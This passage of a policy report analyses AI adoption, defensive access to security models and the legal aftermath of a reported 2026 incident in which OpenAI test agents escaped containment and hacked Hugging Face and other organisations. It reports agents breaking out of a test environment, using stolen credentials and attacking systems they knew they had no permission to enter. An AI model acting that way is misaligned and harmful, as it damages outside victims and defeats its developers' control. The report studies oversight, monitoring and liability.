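More recent evidence is slightly more favourable to adopters. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents attributed some increase in operating profit to AI. Bianchini and colleagues found that 21% of small firms saw a significant or transformational impact. Among Japanese firms, 23% of those using AI throughout the business reported transformational benefits, compared with 2% of those using it for isolated tasks. However, well-run firms may be both more profitable and quicker to adopt AI, and Yotzov and colleagues found higher use among firms that were already more productive. Waiting to adopt AI may greatly reduce income, but the evidence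 does not yet show this clearly.

Slow adopters may also become less able to defend themselves. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). AI tools helped the company detect July's intrusion, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. That speed is a substantial advantage against attackers who gained broad access in less than 13 hours. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own specialists and hardware. A town council that bought the same model would still need complete logs and someone who could act on the findings.

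Security needs to be measured separately from adoption. Suppose a logistics company runs 50 agents, each with its own credentials and spending limit, while a six-person travel agency runs one agent under its owner's login, with access to every booking and payment. The Census figures count each company as one user, but the travel agency may be easier to rob even though it uses agents far less.

Many small firms resemble the travel agency in this respect. Bianchini and colleagues found that 46% had minimal or no security measures, and that a small minority regularly reviewed who had access to their systems.

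### Access to the strongest defensive tools

Some of the most capable security tools are not available to every buyer. In April 2026, Anthropic provided Claude Mythos Preview to organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme to help them secure their software. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. SC Media reports that the US government also temporarily restricted access to Mythos and Fable because of Mythos's offensive ability.

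Restricting access to a model gives defenders time. Suppose a participant uses the model to find a flaw in widely used software, and the software's maker issues an update two weeks later. If attackers get a comparable model after eight weeks, a customer that installs updates within a month will already have fixed the flaw. Small firms without access to the model benefit too, because they need only the update. The Russian-speaking criminal's search for an unreleased Claude model showed that attackers want such models.

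In the same example, a local authority that takes six months to install the update would benefit least, because it would be exposed for about 20 weeks after attackers got the model. The programme also would not find mistakes in software that the authority had commissioned for itself. Selected access may therefore help most where security staff are already strong. How much it would help is uncertain, because Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

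Hugging Face's difficulty in July came instead from suppliers' safeguards, which blocked its requests to leading models on ordinary commercial services. The requests were blocked because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside supplier.

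In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, points out that the attacker's agents worked without restrictions while the victim's investigation stalled. Another specialist told SC Media that he still uses an older Claude model for security work because the safeguards on newer ones increasingly block legitimate analysis. These accounts make it unlikely that Hugging Face's case was unique, but they cannot show how often defenders have this problem.

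Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A supplier that sees an attack command cannot easily tell whether the customer is investigating an attack or preparing one. If it allowed every such request, criminals would describe themselves as investigators, as the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign did. But refusing everyone has less effect when a capable model is free to download, since an attacker can run GLM-5.2 as easily as a victim can.

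The case for restriction is therefore strongest for abilities that free models lack, such as finding and exploiting new flaws at the level of Mythos, and weaker for reading logs, where a free model was good enough. Verified access could reduce the conflict, but companies would have to register beforehand, because a victim cannot wait several days during an intrusion for a supplier to check its identity. After the attack, OpenAI invited Hugging Face to join its private model-evaluation programme, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. This is sound advice for companies with suitable hardware and staff, but many small firms would have to share such a service or buy it from a security company.

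### Proposals and their results

Anthropic released auto mode in stages. It introduced the mode as an option, tested it, and then made it the default for smaller customers while large ones had time to review the change. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic could have learned more by switching a random group of customers first.

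Security prerequisites would require an organisation to have certain protections before it used an agent. This is reasonable for agents that make payments or handle personal data, but a general rule could exclude many small firms. If it demanded more than minimal security, nearly half of those Bianchini and colleagues surveyed would fail. A requirement to approve every action would be worse, because it would impose a large burden for a check that Anthropic's testers mostly failed. Governments could instead require suppliers to turn on basic protections by default, which would reach firms without security staff. No published comparison shows whether organisations subject to such prerequisites have fewer incidents with agents.

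Public digitalisation programmes reach few small firms. About 16% of firms in the OECD survey had benefited from one, and 65% of the rest said the main reason was that they didn't know of any. In Japan, South Korea and Greece, fewer than 5% had received government-supported training. These figures don't measure whether the support helped the firms that received it. ISED Canada's *The SME AI adoption blueprint* sets out the G7 countries' plan to help smaller firms adopt AI. A programme that measures success by the number of new users could widen the gap in protection. Paying for a security review along with the software would cost more per firm but would address both adoption and protection.

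Outside testing has produced a clear but narrow improvement in Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the check. On other attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Every customer who uses auto mode benefits, including those who could not afford such a test. Shared tests across suppliers, like the joint evaluation by Singapore and South Korea, could also help small buyers compare products if the testers publish results for each one.

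In poorer countries, access to AI often depends on basic infrastructure. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI. Use is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan to models that handle Asian languages better. This suggests that developers can raise use without waiting for incomes to rise, although all three countries already had good internet access. Growth in use doesn't show that users are protected, so developers would need to test separately whether safeguards that work in English also catch malicious instructions in Lao or Chichewa.

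## Legal and diplomatic evidence on cross-border risk

Most countries use AI models developed by foreign companies. If a supplier's safeguards fail, people in those countries depend on laws that may not apply to the supplier. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an early test of those laws. OpenAI is a US company, but Hugging Face operates worldwide and has customers in the EU. The agents also took over an application on another company's cloud service.

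Other OpenAI test agents reached organisations further away. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists an earlier case at a German website and reports that agents took data from Australian government sites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Several authorities and victims could act in such cases, but each has only some of the powers needed.

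| Who could act | What they could obtain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Information, court-ordered changes and civil penalties | Proving a public nuisance or misleading statements |
| US federal prosecutors | Criminal penalties | Proving intent when an agent chose the target |
| European Commission | Information, changes to a model or its withdrawal, and fines | An exemption for research and testing |
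| UK prosecutors | Criminal penalties | Proving intent and a link to the UK |
| Hugging Face | Damages | Fitting existing law to an agent's actions |
| Victims in other countries | Damages, probably through a US court | Proving a loss that justifies the cost of a lawsuit |

### Lawsuits in California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading users and the public about its testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. His office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from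 such experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000. It would be $1.75 million if the court counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Under the lower counts, an injunction that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would matter far more than the penalty.

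Bonta still has to prove these allegations, and one of them seems to conflict with OpenAI's technical report. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to the report, OpenAI's own staff discovered the link to Hugging Face. A court could order OpenAI to produce the logs and messages that would show how it found out.

Getting that information has been difficult even for the company's home state. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says it sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Fifteen state attorneys general had already told the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A regulator in a small country with no OpenAI office would have less leverage.

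Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI seven weeks before Bonta did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the case rests on California's computer crime law. LASST also relies on a state rule, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST accuses OpenAI of failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

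The new rule removes a defence, but LASST must still prove the offence, which requires that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were misusing the internal package service, but they did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until after it happened. LASST must also show that it was injured itself, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. A court may consider that too remote from the break-in. LASST doesn't seek damages, so if it won, it would mainly get an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without permission.

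Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, but LASST's founder said LASST went ahead because the company was not taking action. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has instead publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million to support cyber defence across the platform's community. A settlement could fund that quickly, but it would not produce a ruling that later victims could use.

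Foreign victims can also sue in the developer's home courts. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to warn police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. The case does not involve an agent, but it shows a foreign government suing a developer in its home country. A small business that lost €3,000 to an escaped agent would find such a lawsuit far too expensive.

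### Criminal law and intent

US hacking law could apply to the break-in, but it assumes that a person decides to enter a computer. One offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, written for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that OpenAI's conduct could fit this offence because the company gave a hacking task to a highly capable model, switched off safeguards and left a limited connection to outside networks.

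Recklessness applies only to the damage. The access itself must be intentional, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside the test environment. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not fully solve this problem, because both are more useful against a defendant who intended the access but not the harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer who released a self-copying program to enter other people's machines. It spread through university, government and military computers. In a 2021 case, Porsche sent a software update on purpose and damaged a car by accident.

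A prosecutor might argue instead that the agents' purpose counts as the company's, much as an employee's can. Some agents recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. But the law treats an employee as a person capable of intent, and no court has decided whether an AI agent's reasoning can count as intent. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments before they reduce safeguards. Such records could defeat a charge of recklessness, but they could also help a prosecutor if they show that staff understood the danger and went ahead.

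UK law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, so it may not cover careless containment. Parliament could make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently. A broad offence might deter useful security tests, so it would probably need to protect developers who took reasonable precautions. The firm expects the next developer to find it harder to claim that an escape was unforeseeable, because this one drew worldwide attention.

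### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act avoids much of the argument about intent by imposing duties directly on developers. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict their sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026).

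*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. These amounts are large enough to influence a company's decisions, but the fines would go to public budgets, not to Hugging Face.

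On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a panel of scientific advisers that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient.

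Formal EU investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, attributes this timing to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests to the companies and is assessing their answers. It has not found that either company broke the law.

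### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly covers these incidents and that the law's drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. In the same Euronews report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes, a Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

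Parts of the Act support each side. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. That favours OpenAI, because most of the agents involved ran on its unreleased research model. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission can argue that this duty would mean little if every failure during development were exempt.

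The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, so this exclusion may not help the Commission much, even though the agents reached real companies.

Part of the dispute could depend on release dates. A small share of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and two of Anthropic's three incidents involved named Claude models. If any of these models was already on sale in the EU when the tests ran, the developer could not easily describe the work as pre-release research. The Commission has a much weaker case over the unreleased models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* loosely refers to OpenAI having "released" its experimental model. Whether a model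 was released could determine whether EU law applies, though it makes little difference to a nuisance claim in the US.

Timing is another obstacle. OpenAI's agents attacked in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The developers' duties were already in force, but OpenAI could object that a fine would be retroactive. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission found that a company's risk assessment or security was still inadequate after 2 August, or that a company had given false answers to its questions.

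Scannell's reading is the better one for a model that never left the research stage, although it would leave developers least supervised when their safeguards are weakest. The official's interpretation would only partly fix this, because the Commission could act only after an agent had harmed someone. Lawmakers could better close the gap by requiring basic containment for high-risk tests, whether or not the developer plans to release the model. They would still have little power over a developer that does no business in the EU.

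### Carnegie Europe's case for less dependence

Even if a prosecution in Brussels succeeded, European organisations would still be using models that others control. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a July paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) examine this dependence alongside the danger of autonomous cyberattacks. They wrote it with EU funding, before the Hugging Face break-in became public. They argue that the EU's many rules mostly concern human attackers and checks before a product goes on sale. An agent may pass those checks and still behave dangerously when it encounters new tools or hostile text.

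Some of the evidence is too weak to support the argument. The first example is Moltbook, a social network for agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts. A badly configured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens. In another example, a bug caused Microsoft's Copilot to summarise confidential emails for weeks. Both were ordinary software faults. They show that an agent's broad access can make such faults more damaging, but not that agents attack on their own.

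Csernatoni and Pawlak have better evidence on offensive ability. In a test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and completed a simulated 32-step network intrusion. They acknowledge that it struggled against a well-defended network. They also repeat Anthropic's description of the 2025 espionage campaign as an attack without substantial human intervention, although people chose the targets and approved important steps.

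The strongest evidence for dependence is a US government order in June that required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer. The restriction was temporary, but it showed that a decision in Washington could cut off a European hospital or bank from a tool overnight, despite contracts and good security.

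Csernatoni and Pawlak also cite the US defence department's dispute with Anthropic. In February the department demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, Anthropic refused, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a US appeals court upheld the designation in September. Csernatoni and Pawlak infer that US pressure could weaken safeguards on which Europeans rely. This is possible, and the dispute is evidence of such pressure, but Anthropic kept its limits, so it does not yet show that European customers are less protected.

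Hugging Face's use of a downloaded Chinese model complicates the argument that Europe is dependent, because a foreign government can't simply switch off a model that has been downloaded. But a downloadable model may be less capable than the best US ones, and many organisations could not run it themselves. Europe's dependence therefore seems most serious for customers that need the strongest models or buy all their AI as an online service.

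### What the proposals would cost

Csernatoni and Pawlak want rules for agents in operation, including live monitoring, limits on access, logs, and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. These measures resemble the official guidance but would be compulsory for critical sectors. The paper contains no estimate of their cost. Suppose a hospital's agents take 20,000 actions a day and a monitor flags 0.5% of them. If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff will spend more than eight hours a day checking them. The hospital could reduce the work by monitoring only agents that can change records or make payments.

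Csernatoni and Pawlak recognise that hospitals, utilities and local authorities are likely to be the weakest points and will need targeted support. Without that support, a strict rule could lead them to give up useful agents or to comply only on paper. A shared monitoring service would spread the cost, but it would also give attackers a single valuable target.

Another proposal is for the EU's cybersecurity agency and national response teams to share reports of abnormal agent behaviour. This would be comparatively cheap because most of the institutions already exist, and it would produce some of the incident data that company surveys lack. The agencies would first have to agree on what counts as abnormal. Otherwise, they would spend their time separating minor errors, such as failed calendar searches, from real intrusions.

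Csernatoni and Pawlak also want closer oversight of the services that attackers need, such as model access, cloud computing, hosting and payments. For instance, a cloud company could close an account that suddenly starts using hundreds of agents to scan foreign networks. But criminals who steal access keys look like legitimate customers, and those who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't need a model supplier. Oversight would make large operations harder to sustain but would affect careful, small-scale attackers less.

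Reducing dependence on US models is the most expensive proposal and the least specific. The Commission presented a draft Cloud and AI Development Act in June, but Csernatoni and Pawlak expect it to take years to adopt and implement. A cheaper first step would be to require critical services to keep a second model ready and to practise switching to it. This would reduce the damage from another sudden suspension, though it wouldn't give Europe a leading model of its own.

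Csernatoni and Pawlak want international limits on autonomous attacks against hospitals, critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems. They believe the EU could win such limits only if it also had credible deterrence, which it currently lacks. Inspections would reveal little, because a military agent can run on the same servers as a commercial one. A clear rule might still help states judge an attack after it has happened.

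### US and Chinese commitments

Any such limits would need support from the US and China, whose companies develop most leading agents. The two governments have started to talk about AI but have published few details. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September.

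President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

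These descriptions could refer to different rules. Human control might mean that an officer approves each strike, that an operator can stop a system, or that a person sets its goal and leaves it to work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have met the last definition, since people had given them a task. Until the governments agree on written definitions, each can claim to comply while following its own version.

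The US has obtained more specific promises from its own companies. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls, against which the companies will presumably be judged, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

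The table separates the form of each commitment from the conduct that would give outsiders reason to trust it.

| Commitment | Form | Conduct to look for |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | US announcement | Officials use the channel during an incident and get a prompt answer |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks | Both governments publish the same rules |
| AI under human control | Chinese account of the summit | China defines the term and applies it to its own agents |
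| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken remarks | Both armed forces adopt it in their orders and purchasing rules |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | Written, voluntary US accord | Auditors report failures and companies correct them |

A written promise is easier to check than a remark to reporters, but it can still be vague or go unenforced. The accord is the easiest of these commitments to test because it sets dates. By January, outsiders should be able to see whether all six companies have hired auditors. It will take longer to learn whether the auditors can inspect test environments and whether companies will delay profitable work when an audit finds problems. California's suit suggests one way voluntary promises could be enforced, because a company that publicly claims to follow a safety practice but does not may be misleading its customers.

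Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that international norms on state behaviour in cyberspace assume that people intend the actions they cover. They point out that UN discussions cover the responsibility of states but not autonomous defences. An automated system might, for example, isolate an electrical substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading. If this also cut power to a neighbouring country, the two governments would have to decide whether to treat the event as an accident or an attack. The G7's AI process does not clarify who would be responsible either.

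A state is responsible for the cyber operations it runs, even when an agent chooses an unexpected target, but it is not normally responsible for everything a private company does on its territory. The US government would therefore have a strong argument that OpenAI's escape was not an act of the state. A foreign government under attack might be slow to accept that argument if OpenAI also supplied the US military.

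### Identity across borders

One proposed remedy is to give agents identities that other countries can recognise. NIST is working on this through its standards initiative, which Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity* describes as focused on verification and authentication. With such an identity, a German supplier could check that a purchasing agent belonged to a particular Canadian company and had authority to spend €5,000. Each operator on Moltbook controlled nearly 90 accounts on average, which suggests that an identity should be traceable to the person or company responsible as well as to the agent.

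Identifying agents would help with ordinary business, but it would have done little against the July intrusion. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, and an intruder has no reason to present its real identity. Services could refuse every unidentified agent, but they would then need a reliable way to tell agents from people and conventional software. Small developers might also struggle to pay for certification.

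If most of the world relied on a US register of agent identities, an order like the one in June could cut off foreign companies' agents as well as their models. Several national or industry bodies could instead issue identities under a common standard, as different authorities already issue security certificates for websites. That would reduce dependence on the US, but every country would have to decide which foreign issuers to trust.

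### Liability across borders

California's ban on the "AI did it" defence would be a useful model for other countries because it imposes little burden and leaves courts to decide the rest of the case, including whether the developer or the deployer could have prevented the harm. It would stop both from blaming a machine that cannot pay damages.

A stricter rule would make developers pay for any damage by agents that escape from high-risk tests, even if the developers had taken care. It suits these tests because outsiders receive no direct benefit and cannot protect themselves in advance. Foreign victims would also not have to prove negligence using logs that the developer holds. The main objection is that the rule could discourage developers from searching their own records and disclosing what they find, as Anthropic did. Lower penalties for developers that search, report and preserve evidence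 would reduce that problem, as long as victims still received full compensation.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, will make claims easier for consumers. It treats software as a product and does not require proof of fault. However, it covers only individuals harmed by products on the market, so it would not help a company attacked by an unreleased test model. Even a victim with a valid claim can collect only if the defendant has assets within reach. A German court can enforce a judgment against a developer with European income, but collecting from a company with none may require a second case abroad.

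### Incident notices across borders

Early notice from the agent's operator would probably bring victims the quickest practical benefit, because the operator has a fuller record of the attack, as eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* explains. The notice could list the accounts and credentials the agent used, the data it took and the other systems it reached, so the victim could search for specific traces instead of replacing every password.

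Existing duties do not fully cover cross-border incidents. EU data protection law makes the victim of a breach responsible for reporting it. The AI Act requires developers of powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the research exemption may limit that duty. Neither law gives a company in Australia or Brazil a right to the developer's logs.

Countries could agree that a developer must notify the victim and one national response team, which would pass the warning to teams in other affected countries. This would matter most in a large incident. If agents entered 40 organisations in 12 countries, the developer might otherwise have to complete a dozen different forms while still trying to stop the attack. The agreement would also need to require monitoring, because developers have less incentive to look for incidents if the reporting deadline starts only when they discover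 one.

Governments will hesitate to share some details, because a full report may describe an unknown software flaw that the recipient could use for espionage before anyone fixes it. The first message could therefore include only the source of the attack, the affected addresses and the steps taken to stop it. The developer could report the flaw to the software's maker and give the other countries the details once an update is available.

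Even a short message between the US and China could prevent a mistake. A ministry that detects hundreds of skilled intruders may suspect a foreign military, and a call within an hour could explain that a company had lost control of a test. But a government could also use the story of an escaped agent to excuse deliberate espionage. The receiving government would therefore want evidence it could check against its own records, such as exact login times and the commands the agents had run. The two governments could practise this exchange with an invented incident before a real one occurs.
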